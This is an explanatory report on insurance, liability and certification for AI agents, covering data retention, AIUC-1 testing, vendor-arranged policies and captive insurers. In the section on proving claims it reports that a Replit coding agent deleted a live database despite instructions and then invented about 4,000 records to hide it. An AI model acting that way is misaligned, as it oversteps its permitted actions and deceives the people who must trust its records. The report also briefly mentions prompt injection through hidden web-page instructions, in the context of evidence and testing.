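Anthropic's commercial terms set no retention period. They require Anthropic to destroy a customer's prompts and outputs on request, except for backups and copies it must keep by law. But business customers had to accept 30-day retention to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most powerful models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026).

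OpenAI, by contrast, offers a Zero Data Retention option, under which it doesn't keep prompts or responses after processing a request. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing safety checks examine each interaction separately, while some serious risks appear only across several. OpenAI is testing a system called Private Safety Processing to find such patterns. Axios reports that the system sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models* adds that the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys that the customer controls.

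A similar design could work for coverage. An insurer needs to know that the retailer's agent has stopped asking for approval before large refunds, but it doesn't need to read what shoppers wrote.

Anthropic's terms bar it from training models on business customers' content, and OpenAI trains on such data only if the customer opts in. These limits don't settle whether a provider may use the data for insurance, because setting a premium isn't training. But Anthropic must also treat prompts and outputs as confidential, and may share them only with employees, agents and advisers who need them. That list probably doesn't include an outside insurer, so a bundle that sent content to one would need an extra clause or the customer's consent.

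### Proving a claim without the provider's logs

A customer that opts out of retention can still prove a claim if it keeps its own records, because zero retention removes only the provider's copy of a conversation. A retailer that built its own agent can record every prompt, answer and tool call, along with the model version and filter settings. If it bought the agent from an application developer, it should make sure the contract gives it access to these records.

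Customers need their own logs even if the provider keeps data for the usual 30 days. A shopper may sue over a refund six months later, when the provider's copy is probably gone. Records of old settings can matter too, because the copyright indemnities from OpenAI and Microsoft depend on which settings the customer used.

Customers can also destroy evidence by accident. OpenAI lets enterprise customers manage conversation records through a compliance service but warns that they can't recover anything they delete. An employee who deletes old conversations could destroy the only proof of what the agent promised.

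The provider may doubt a log that only the customer has held, and the agent might have tampered with it. Trout and colleagues describe how a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions to make no changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover it up. The log therefore has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. The retailer could also send the insurer a daily cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the log that would no longer match if anyone changed the text. The insurer could later check that the log was unaltered without having held the conversations.

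Some evidence comes from outside both companies. If hidden instructions on a web page misled the agent, the page's owner may have changed or removed the page by the time anyone investigates. The log should therefore include the text the agent read, not just the page's address.

### Deciding whether the model or the deployment failed

To limit correlated losses, some insurers exclude harm caused by failures in the underlying model. Such an insurer pays for the false refunds if an investigation finds that the way the retailer set up the agent caused them, but not if it finds that the model did. In that case, the retailer can recover only what its contracts with its suppliers allow. A provider that covered only its model's failures would pay only if the model was found to be the cause. A retailer with both kinds of coverage could still go unpaid if the insurer blamed the model and the provider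 blamed the setup.

Trout and colleagues suggest that investigators run the same prompts on the model without the customer's software. Investigators can also examine any data the customer used for fine-tuning, check which documents the agent retrieved, and see whether the system prompt put unreasonable pressure on the model.

Suppose the retailer's instructions include the sentence "Never let a shopper leave unhappy." Investigators replay the conversation 1,000 times with that sentence and 1,000 times without it, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The agent invents a refund 40 times with the sentence and 4 times without it. A rival model given the same full instructions invents a refund only 5 times. Either better instructions from the retailer or a better model would therefore have prevented most of the false promises. The tests measure how much each change would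 help, but the parties have to decide in the contract who is responsible.

The provider has advantages as an investigator. It may have the only copy of a retired model version, and it can examine the model's internal activity, which it would hesitate to show outsiders because of trade secrets. But if it finds its own model at fault, it must pay the claim and may give evidence to thousands of other customers who used the same version. If it blames the retailer's instructions, it may owe nothing. The retailer has an incentive to blame the model, and is unlikely to volunteer that it ignored warnings from its own tests.

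Trout and colleagues cite evidence from cyber insurance that companies and insurers sometimes suppress investigation findings to avoid creating proof of negligence. A coverage contract could reduce this problem by naming an outside investigator in advance and requiring the provider to keep old model versions available for testing.

Full investigations would make sense only for large losses. Replaying 1,000 conversations wouldn't be worthwhile for one $100 refund, but it might be for 5,000 refunds totaling $500,000. For small claims, the provider could pay up to a fixed limit without asking who was at fault. This would make the retailer slightly less careful but save both sides the cost of arguing.

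### What happened when an insurer monitored drivers

Some of the best evidence on monitoring comes from car insurance. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied a voluntary program at a large US insurer, using records of more than one million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug a device into their car that tracked mileage, speed, night driving and hard braking for up to six months. Drivers got an average discount of 4.6% for joining, and a score based on this data then raised or lowered their renewal price.

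Jin and Vasserman compared each driver's claims during and after monitoring, using unmonitored drivers to remove general trends. They found that drivers were about 30% safer while the device was in the car. This change in behavior explained 64% of the difference in risk between monitored and unmonitored drivers. The rest arose because safer drivers were more likely to volunteer. Monitoring scores also predicted claims after monitoring ended. The fifth of drivers with the best scores were then about 60% safer than those who had declined monitoring, and the fifth with the worst scores were about 40% riskier.

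Only about 10–20% of drivers completed the monitoring program. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would have needed to gain $93 to accept monitoring, partly because of the lost privacy and the effort of driving more carefully.

Because the insurer kept the scores to itself, it could offer safe drivers a lower price than its rivals did and still earn a higher markup (NBER, *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*, 2021). Compared with a simulated market without monitoring, the insurer's annual profit per driver was $7.90 (24%) higher, its rivals' profits were $6.20 lower, and customers gained $11.60.

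Jin and Vasserman also simulated a rule that made the insurer share its scores. If the insurer kept the scores private and set the most profitable prices, it would offer a 22.1% discount for joining, and 4.4% of drivers in the market would accept monitoring. If it had to share them, it would cut the discount to 8.3%, and 3.4% would accept. Customers would gain $4.70 a year with private scores and $2.20 with shared ones, both relative to the prices the insurer actually charged. Jin and Vasserman therefore suggest a patent-like rule that would let the insurer keep the data private for a short time before sharing them. The simulation assumes that rivals have no monitoring programs of their own.

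Monitoring would probably also make AI customers more careful about choices they control, such as whether employees approve refunds. The drivers became riskier again once the device was removed, which suggests that continuous telemetry would work better than a single audit. Careful businesses would probably also be more likely to volunteer for monitoring, so it wouldn't explain the whole difference in claims between businesses that volunteer and those that don't.

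The 30% figure doesn't carry over, however. The device in the car measured the driver's behavior, but telemetry from an AI agent reflects both the retailer's care and the quality of the provider's model. Participation could also be very different, because the car insurer had to pay for data that drivers could refuse to share or take their business elsewhere to protect, while Anthropic could make data retention a condition of access to its strongest models. Providers already collect usage data for billing and to detect abuse, so a rule that made them share it would discourage collection less than in Jin and Vasserman's simulation.

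### General Motors and consent

Allegations against the car maker General Motors (GM) illustrate the risk of a company passing on data without clear permission. According to Fortune (2025), GM encouraged car buyers until 2024 to join a program called Smart Driver. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that GM used a misleading sign-up process and sold precise location and driving data from millions of vehicles without drivers' consent. Some of the data went to consumer reporting agencies for use in insurance.

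GM settled, and the FTC's order became final in January 2026 (MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026)). For five years, GM may not give drivers' location or behavior data to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years, it must let drivers obtain and delete their data and, with a few exceptions, get their explicit consent before collecting, using or sharing data from their vehicles. The order doesn't stop insurers from pricing by behavior. The FTC told commenters that GM drivers could still send their data directly to their insurers in return for discounts.

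The order protects consumers, so it bears on a retailer's logs, which contain shoppers' messages and addresses. It isn't a direct precedent for data about the retailer's filter settings. A retailer that agrees to share its logs may not have its shoppers' consent. Coverage that relied on settings and counts of tool calls would intrude much less on privacy than coverage that required transcripts.

### How long loss data stays useful

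Trout and colleagues doubt that years of claims data would give a provider or insurer an advantage that no newcomer could match, because AI changes so fast that the data lose their value within months. They note that the length of tasks agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, while insurers can take a year or more to learn from a claim.

Estimates by Trout and colleagues show how quickly incident rates can go out of date. From 2023 to 2025, an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year, while an index of use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% in two years. An insurer that used the 2023 rate in 2025 would have expected about five times as many incidents as occurred. Trout and colleagues caution that the data are too noisy for firm conclusions, and that the indexes combine very different kinds of harm.

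Some information stays useful when the model changes. The cost of a leaked address or a copied chapter depends more on courts and laws than on the model version. Customers' habits may also persist, as they did among the monitored drivers, whose scores still predicted claims after the device was removed. A retailer that ignores alerts from one model will probably ignore them from the next.

A provider also starts receiving data on a new model as soon as customers use it, while an outside insurer has to wait for claims. This early access is more valuable when old data quickly become useless, so rapid change may strengthen the provider's position even as it makes an insurer's archive less valuable.

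Sharing telemetry would reduce this advantage. Trout and colleagues argue that AI failure rates are less sensitive than the data cyber insurers handle, because knowing how often a model invents facts can't help an attacker or identify anyone. But they expect governments will have to require some disclosure, because developers are unlikely to voluntarily report near misses that could damage their reputations.

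## Coverage from outside insurers arranged through the AI vendor

A vendor that won't report its near misses may still let an outside company test its product, especially if passing helps it win customers. Some insurers will write a policy based on such tests, and the vendor can then advertise its AI agents as insured. Unlike the vendor's own indemnity, this cover brings in money from outside its corporate group. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, announced such an arrangement in February 2026.

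### From test to policy at ElevenLabs

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) first tested the agents against its own standard, AIUC-1. ElevenLabs reports 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, with scenarios based on real failures such as prompt injection and hallucinations (false statements a model makes up). AIUC scores the results and certifies the agents that pass, and insurers use the score to write a policy.

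TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) summarizes an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist. It explains that a vendor names its three to five biggest risks and buys cover for them. ElevenLabs' policy covers financial loss from hallucinations, leaked data and unauthorized advice. Traditional insurers carry the risk.

| Step | Who pays | Who can refuse |
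| --- | --- | --- |
| Certification | The vendor pays for the tests and the audit | AIUC can withhold the certificate |
| Policy | The vendor, as policyholder, pays the premium | The insurer can decline the vendor or exclude a risk |
| Sale | The customer pays the vendor for access | The vendor can decline to promise more than its usual terms |
| Claim | The insurer pays what the vendor owes | The insurer can dispute the cover, and the vendor can deny that it owes anything |

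Customers are most likely to be disappointed when they make a claim. An ordinary liability policy held by the vendor pays only what the vendor legally owes. If the vendor's contract caps its liability at the retailer's $60,000 in annual fees, the insurer would pay at most $60,000 of a $500,000 loss from false refunds, even if the policy limit is higher. To recover more, the retailer would need a higher cap in its contract, additional insured status on the vendor's policy, or its own policy.

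*Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that AIUC planned at its launch to cover both vendors and their customers. ElevenLabs tells business customers that they can now insure against an agent giving wrong information, but doesn't say whether its own policy protects them. Its announcement names no insurer and gives no limit, premium or exclusions, so customers can't judge what the cover is worth without asking for the policy.

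ElevenLabs also hasn't said how many of the 5,835 tests its agents failed. Even a perfect result wouldn't rule out many mistakes. Spread evenly, the tests come to about 417 per category. If an agent passed all 417, and the tests were independent, that would show with 95% confidence only that its failure rate was below about 0.7%. At 0.7%, a retailer with 70,000 conversations a year would have roughly 500 failures. The true number should be lower, since most shoppers aren't trying to trick the agent, but the tests alone don't show how much lower.

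Customers have configured more than three million agents on ElevenLabs' platform, each with its own instructions and data. The company claims that these agents are "up to 75%" of the way to certification because the platform already includes many of the safeguards. One customer, whose agent handles property inquiries, earned a certificate in four weeks with help from ElevenLabs' engineers. The built-in safeguards probably save customers a lot of work, but they may also make switching to another vendor harder.

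ElevenLabs doesn't explain what the 75% measures. If it means three-quarters of the standard's 50 or so requirements, about a dozen remain. Those probably concern things only the customer controls, such as the accuracy of its refund policy and which records the agent can open. They could matter more than the other requirements in cases involving a false refund or a leaked address.

### What AIUC-1 requires and how often it changes

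AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the technical tests check for unsafe tool calls, harmful output, hallucinations, prompt injection and leaks. A separate auditor examines the company itself. Sensiba, which is provisionally accredited to do these audits, says auditors must review the live product's code, configuration and logs. Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and BSI offers an audit of a vendor's policies and operations through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

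The full audit happens once a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. It also revises the standard quarterly to reflect new research and incidents. This is fast for a certification scheme, but AI products can change faster. If a vendor switches to a new model the week after a test, its customers could use that model for almost three months before AIUC tests it again.

Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The vendor decides which agent to submit and which tools and data flows count as part of it. A vendor could therefore certify an agent that only answers questions and sell one that also issues refunds. Some of the safety and society controls require judgment, and a vendor can meet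 those with documents alone.

Until recently, the scheme rested entirely on AIUC's own authority. AIUC accredits its own auditors, whereas accredited bodies certify companies against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. In October 2026, AIUC gained a more established partner in the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Their new service combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's widely used review of a company's security controls, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the two organizations call it the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI agents. The AICPA's involvement should add credibility, but SOC 2 has had trouble with auditors who promise a fast and easy result.

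### Cloud partnerships, performance guarantees and Armilla

Through Google Cloud's Risk Protection Program, customers can buy cyber insurance from Beazley, Chubb or Munich Re that expressly includes AI workloads on Google's cloud. The customer is the policyholder and the insurer pays it directly, so the liability cap in Google's contract doesn't limit the payment. Customers can send the insurers an automated report on their security settings. The report helps insurers judge the risk of stolen data, but it contains little about whether an AI agent will invent a refund policy. Google doesn't appear to bear any of the losses, so the program gives it less reason to improve its models than an indemnity would.

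Munich Re has also insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Its aiSure program treats a hallucination as an insurable error, like other product failures, according to AI Standard of Care. A vendor can use this kind of cover to guarantee its customers a certain level of performance and have the insurer pay if the model falls short.

Suppose a vendor guarantees a retailer that its agent will misstate the refund policy in no more than 1% of 70,000 conversations a year, or 700 times. The agent makes 1,000 such mistakes, each costing the retailer $100. The vendor owes the retailer $30,000 for the 300 extra mistakes and recovers it from the insurer. The retailer bears the first $70,000, so it still has a reason to check the agent's work. Nobody has to prove that the vendor was careless, but the two companies must agree in advance on what counts as a mistake and who counts them. Such a guarantee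 would be hard to write for leaked addresses, because a single leak can do serious harm.

Armilla, a Canadian company, offers performance warranties too, but its main product is a liability policy. It is a Lloyd's coverholder, which means it can write policies on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's of London. It insures both AI vendors and businesses that use AI (Lloyd's, *Armilla AI*). In January 2026, it raised its maximum limit to $25 million per organization (Armilla AI, 2026). The policy covers other people's financial losses from hallucinations, wrong decisions by agents, defamation, property damage and privacy leaks that don't involve a break-in. Armilla had been selling AI liability cover since April 2025, so ElevenLabs' policy was probably not the world's first, except among policies that cover voice agents and rely on AIUC-1.

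A $25 million limit is ample for one retailer but may not be for a vendor, whose limit has to cover claims from all its customers. If one faulty update cost 50 retailers $500,000 each, their claims would use up the limit. With 100 retailers, each could recover only half its loss, even if the vendor accepted full responsibility.

Armilla's policy can also accompany a cyber policy from Chaucer, one of the Lloyd's insurers behind it. Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* explains that Chaucer's policy, with a limit of $10 million, responds first to breaches and outages, while Armilla's handles liability specific to AI. The retailer would claim from Chaucer if a hacker stole its order histories, and from Armilla if its agent showed one shopper's history to another. It would be harder to tell which policy applied if a stranger tricked the agent with a message,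 but buying the two together makes it less likely that each insurer will say the other should pay.

### Policies sold separately from access

A business can also buy AI insurance without involving its vendor. In November 2026, Cowbell announced a policy for small and medium-sized US companies that use AI agents. It goes on sale on January 1, 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The policy applies to an "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, exposing data or producing inaccurate output.

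This trigger fits agents much better than the providers' copyright indemnities do, because it covers the business's own losses as well as claims by others. In one of Cowbell's examples, an agent misreads approval records and pays for canceled orders, and one supplier goes bankrupt before returning the money. Another agent gets stuck in a loop, keeps launching agents and runs up a large bill. That bill is income for the AI provider, so an outside insurer has a stronger interest in strict spending limits than the provider does.

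The retailer's leak and copied text both appear to fall within Cowbell's description. Coverage for the false refunds is less certain, because Cowbell's list of third-party claims includes discrimination, infringement, injury and property damage but not purely financial loss. However, the list is not exhaustive, and in another of Cowbell's examples a bookkeeping firm's clients sue over tax penalties that the firm's agent caused. A retailer should find out whether such refunds are covered before it buys.

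Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, reports that Cowbell will assess how a business monitors and controls its agents and how much authority they have. The company offers connectors for businesses that use Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini, so the cover isn't tied to one provider. Cowbell will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, so state regulators have not approved its wording or prices. If a non-admitted insurer fails, state guarantee funds generally don't pay its customers' claims.

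Cowbell can raise its price or decline to renew, but it can't stop a bad refund as the agent makes it. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that appeared in October 2026, intends to stop such errors as they happen. According to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026), it lists every agent a company runs, measures each one's risk, and repeats the measurement whenever the model, tools or data change. It also checks every decision against the company's own rules and blocks those that break them. Harbor then insures the remaining risk and, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), wants to put its own money behind it.

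Harbor would therefore pay for a bad decision that it failed to block. This gives it a better incentive than an auditor or an ordinary software supplier has, though it could make Harbor too cautious. Blocking a refund never leads to a claim against Harbor, but the retailer may lose the shopper if the refund was legitimate. Letting the customer write the rules reduces this danger. A more basic problem is that Harbor could run out of money to pay claims. It has raised $10 million, which also has to pay for staff and software, so 20 customers with losses of $500,000 each could exhaust it. A business would want to know which larger insurer, if any, backs Harbor's promise to pay.

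### Whether vendors can pay for an honest test

Supporters of AIUC's model expect outside insurance to make vendors act more safely. Trout and colleagues argue that a small vendor can't credibly promise to cover losses from its own funds, so it buys insurance to win contracts with large companies. To get the insurance, it has to adopt the safeguards that insurers require. The threat of losing a contract probably matters more than the price of the policy. A vendor might not bother to improve its safeguards to save $50,000 in premiums, but it would work hard to keep a $5 million customer.

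In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani adds that insurers have reasons to set moderate requirements, since nobody buys the insurance if they are too strict and the insurers pay for the accidents if they are too lax. He and Kvist cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which fire insurers backed when electricity was new and which still tests electrical products.

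People at AIUC wrote much of the literature that favors this model, and the host of The Cognitive Revolution invested in the company. Kvist predicted in 2025 that insurance for AI agents would be a $500 billion market by 2030, larger than cyber insurance. Few people without a stake in the model have tested the argument for it, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Zeltser sees a conflict of interest because AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC also helps vendors fix gaps before it tests them. The vendor chooses its own auditor, and auditors want repeat business. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

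AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if the agents they certified caused losses. How strong this reply is depends on how much of those losses AIUC bears. That share doesn't appear to be public, and Kvist has said that traditional insurers currently hold the risk. Suppose AIUC earned $100,000 from a vendor and bore 5% of its claims. If a careless certificate led to $1 million of claims, AIUC would pay $50,000 and still be $50,000 ahead. With a 20% share, it would pay $200,000 and lose $100,000 overall. Publishing the share would be an easy way for AIUC to answer its critics.

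The traditional insurers have enough at stake to want honest tests, and they can stop relying on AIUC if claims turn out higher than its scores implied, but they may be slow to do so in a new market. Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it gathers data, and insurers that want early customers may also accept prices that don't reflect the risk.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) criticizes bills that would have developers of the most advanced models hire government-licensed organizations to check their safety. One example is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026. Weil would instead require the developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would choose and pay the evaluator, or do the evaluation itself, and would lose money if the assessment was too generous. The government would set the minimum coverage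 and check that insurers could pay, which require little expertise in AI.

Weil's explanation of why UL still works, even though manufacturers now pay for its tests, also helps show where AIUC's conflict of interest is most serious. People who buy a lamp are usually the ones a bad lamp would hurt, so they want the UL mark to be reliable. Similarly, a retailer loses money on false refunds, so it wants an honest test for them. It has less reason to demand a good test for leaks or copied text, because the shopper and the author suffer much of the harm and neither helps choose the agent.

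Weil's remedy also requires insurers to carry enough of the risk. A catastrophe could cost more than any insurer can pay, so an insurer has no more reason than a paid auditor to assess that risk carefully. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their assessments, hold them liable for false ones and leave the most extreme risks under public oversight.

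## Self-insurance and captive insurers owned by AI companies

Insurers sell AI liability cover with limits of up to about $50 million, but a provider's promises to its customers could cost it billions. A provider that wants to promise more than insurers will back has to use its own money. It can pay claims as they arrive, set money aside for them, or fund a captive insurer that it owns. Customers may not notice the difference between these arrangements until many of them claim at once.

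### How a captive works

Suppose a provider promises to pay up to $100 million a year for its customers' losses. To set up a captive insurer, it chooses a state or country with suitable laws, puts in starting capital and gets a license from the insurance regulator there. The captive issues a policy to the provider, which pays it a yearly premium. The regulator requires the captive to hold reserves against future claims. The captive might bear the first $20 million of losses and buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, for the other $80 million. When customers claim, the provider pays them and collects from the captive, which collects anything above $20 million from the reinsurer.

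The customers usually have no contract with the captive. Their claim is against the provider, so they still depend on its finances.

| Arrangement | Where the money is | If the provider runs short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfunded indemnity | In the provider's general funds | Customers compete with its other creditors |
| Money set aside | In an account the provider controls | The provider can usually spend it on something else |
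| Captive without reinsurance | In a separate company in the same group | The regulator limits what the provider can take out |
| Captive with reinsurance | Partly in the captive, partly with a reinsurer | The reinsurer still owes its share |

Apart from any reinsurance, the captive's main contribution is to make the provider's own money harder to spend on anything else.

Captives are common in other industries. In *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*, Naik (2026) reports that there are more than 6,000 worldwide, with about $240 billion in premiums, nearly a fifth more than two years earlier. Oil and gas companies pioneered them five decades ago to cover disasters such as oil spills. The growth Naik describes comes from data center construction and the risk of storms and floods, and has little to do with what AI models do. But according to CSIS, Microsoft, Meta and Google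 have used captives since the 2010s for some of their cyber risks and their liability as online platforms, so the largest AI companies already know how to run one.

### When a promise to customers counts as insurance

In 2018 Microsoft settled a dispute with Washington State, whose insurance regulator considered captives like Microsoft's unlawful, according to the headline of a trade report that Trout cites. The dispute concerned licensing and the state's tax on insurance premiums. A company can therefore face a dispute under insurance law even when its captive covers only the company itself.

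Covering customers raises a separate legal question of whether the provider is selling insurance to the public, which requires a license. State definitions of insurance vary, but US courts often consider whether a promise to cover losses is a minor part of a sale or its main purpose, and whether it covers faults in the product or losses with other causes. If a provider repaid a retailer for refunds that its model invented, the promise would look like a warranty. If it also paid when the retailer's own staff had entered the wrong refund policy, or when a thief tricked the agent, the promise would look more like insurance. Charging separately for cover, as usage-based pricing would, probably also makes the promise look more like insurance, since the retailer is then visibly buying protection.

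A pure captive can't insure the provider's customers directly, because it insures only its owner's group. The provider could instead promise in its sales contract to cover customers' losses and have the captive insure that cost, or it could own a fully licensed insurer, as Tesla does. The first option is much easier, but it gives the provider a reason to cover only faults in its own model.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have arranged

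In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with the help of the insurance broker Aon. Another source told the newspaper that the figure was much lower, according to Reuters reporter Dey's summary. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might need for the lawsuits against it. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money and had discussed a captive insurer. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* puts the investors' money at roughly $60 billion.

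Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, five times the higher figure for OpenAI's cover, to settle a copyright suit by a group of authors. A source told the Financial Times that Anthropic was partly using its own funds for settlements, but EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) found it still unclear in May how much of the $1.5 billion the company would pay directly. The suit was over Anthropic's own conduct, not a customer's use of its model, but it still matters to customers because such settlements may draw on the same funds that back their indemnities.

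CSIS reports that both companies have explored captives, whereas Dey's summary mentions only OpenAI. Neither company appears to have announced one since. The best evidence of later activity is an undated OpenAI job advertisement for a Head of Insurance and Risk Management, who will lead the evaluation of whether a captive is feasible, where to locate it and how much capital it needs. OpenAI apparently hadn't decided whether to form a captive when it posted the advertisement, but it was serious enough to ask for substantial experience of setting them up.

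### How one defect changes the cost

This original example uses illustrative numbers. A provider promises each of its 10,000 customers $1 million of cover, and each customer has a 1% chance per year of making a full claim.

If the claims are independent, the provider can expect 100 a year, at a total cost of $100 million. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year falls from the average, is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 10 claims. A captive with $130 million could therefore cover losses up to three standard deviations above the average, and would run out of money in fewer than two years out of 1,000.

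If there is also a 1% chance each year that a defect in the provider's model causes 2,000 customers to claim in full, the average loss rises by only about $20 million. But in a year with the defect, the provider owes $2 billion to those 2,000 customers and about $80 million to the other 8,000.

| | Independent claims only | With the shared defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average yearly loss | $100 million | About $120 million |
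| Average loss per customer | $10,000 | About $12,000 |
| Loss in a bad year | $130 million | About $2.1 billion |
| Chance of a year that bad | Under 0.2% | 1% |

The extra $20 million a year would take a century to build up to $2 billion, ignoring interest, and the defect has about a 10% chance of appearing within the first ten years. The provider therefore needs the capital from the start. If investors want 8% a year on that capital, beyond what the reserves earn, $2 billion costs $160 million a year, which is more than all the expected claims. A provider that charged customers only for the average loss would charge less than half of what the cover costs.

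Shared defects also worry outside insurers. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers can't afford a provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". A similar failure happened with conventional software in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted many unrelated businesses at once.

An outside insurer can spread this risk across providers, but only a little, because the AI market is concentrated. Trout and colleagues estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold 80% of it. If their shares were equal, an insurer with 10,000 business customers would have about 2,700 using each company's models. A defect that hit a fifth of one provider's customers, as in the example, would cause about 540 claims. With ordinary claims included, the bad year would cost the insurer about $635 million instead of $2.1 billion, though such years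 would come about three times as often. A provider's own captive can't spread the risk this way because all its customers use that provider's models.

The 80% figure is a share of the market for access, not of deployments. Many businesses use more than one provider, and a defect may affect only one version of a model or one kind of task. A realistic estimate of the worst year would need data on which businesses run which version, and only the providers have most of that data.

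### Whether providers could pay

A provider's promise to pay $1 million is worth much less if the provider doesn't have enough assets to pay it. Trout considers whether AI companies could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, about the most he thinks insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, because each has hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets. Small developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic are in between, because they might be able to raise the money if the disaster had not scared investors away.

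Trout's figures date from mid-2025, so they probably understate what OpenAI and Anthropic could raise now. But much of these companies' value lies in algorithms and staff, which are hard to turn into cash, and California law makes it difficult to stop staff from leaving for a rival. A defect that brought thousands of claims could drive away customers, staff and investors at once. That would weaken the provider's ability to pay just as the claims arrived, which is a good argument for keeping reserves where the provider can't easily reach them.

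Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, gave as the first reason for compulsory insurance that developers may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. In a later article, he changed his mind about how important this problem is. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. This is a guess about two people, and it concerns only how careful they would be. A customer with a $1 million claim would want the cash to be there whether or not it made anyone more careful.

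### The case for captives

The most practical argument for a captive is that other insurers don't sell enough cover. If OpenAI really could buy no more than $300 million, the alternative to a captive was to have no dedicated cover for losses above that amount. A captive can also insure an unusual risk without waiting for the market to develop a policy, and it has to file fewer prices and policy wordings with regulators.

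A captive also knows more than an outside insurer. The provider's engineers can tell it about near misses, internal test results and a retired model's faults without giving away trade secrets. If the provider makes its model safer, claims fall and the whole saving stays in the group. An outside insurer might keep part of the saving, or might not believe the improvement was real until it saw a year or two of claims. Naik reports that the roughly 150 US captives rated by AM Best, a credit rating company, saved more than $8 billion over five years, and their owners can reinvest the premiums. The savings figure doesn't show whether captives reduced accidents.

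Captives can buy cover directly from reinsurers, which partly answers the complaint that nobody outside the company checks the risk. A reinsurer liable for $80 million of a $100 million loss would want to see the provider's tests and might demand changes. But reinsurers dislike correlated losses, so they may refuse to cover the risks that most need an outside check.

Most of a provider's incentive to build a safer model comes from its promise to pay, with or without a captive. The captive adds a yearly estimate of what that promise will cost. A manager who wants to release a new agent might have to explain why it would raise the division's premium by $5 million, which could lead to a more careful discussion than an unpriced indemnity would.

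### Trout's case against pure captives

Trout thinks pure captives do little or nothing about the main reasons AI companies take too little care. His argument is more about catastrophes than false refunds.

One of his reasons is that the most successful AI company may be too optimistic, having moved faster than the others because it underestimated the dangers. Economists call this the winner's curse. An outside insurer that saw more danger would charge more or refuse to sell coverage, but a captive's managers work for the company, so they have little power to overrule its founders. Ordinary insurers also fear losing customers if their credit rating falls, while a pure captive has no outside customers.

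A captive does equally little to counter the pressure to race. Suppose a provider decides to release a model two months early, and its captive raises the premium by $50 million in response. The money moves from one company in the group to another, so the group is no poorer unless a loss occurs. If an outside insurer charged the same $50 million, the provider would have to weigh a real cost against the profit from an early release.

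Trout's remaining argument is that a captive has less reason to fund safety research than an insurer covering the whole industry would. A provider that discovers how to control an untrustworthy agent pays the full cost of the research, and its rivals can copy the result. Its captive gains only from the provider's own lower losses, while an industry-wide insurer would gain from lower losses at every company.

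Trout cites two kinds of evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks: press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence supports his view that the industry invests too little in safety, but it doesn't compare companies with and without captives. A captive also seems no worse for safety than the unfunded indemnity it would replace. The argument is much stronger against letting a captive satisfy a legal requirement to buy insurance, because the company could then comply without any outsider examining the risk.

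### A mandate for catastrophic cover

This is why Trout's proposed mandate would bar pure captives. It would require a few leading developers to carry about $2 billion or more of catastrophic cover from an insurer with a high credit rating. The law would list the catastrophes to be covered, including some that policies usually exclude, such as attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from chemical or biological weapons.

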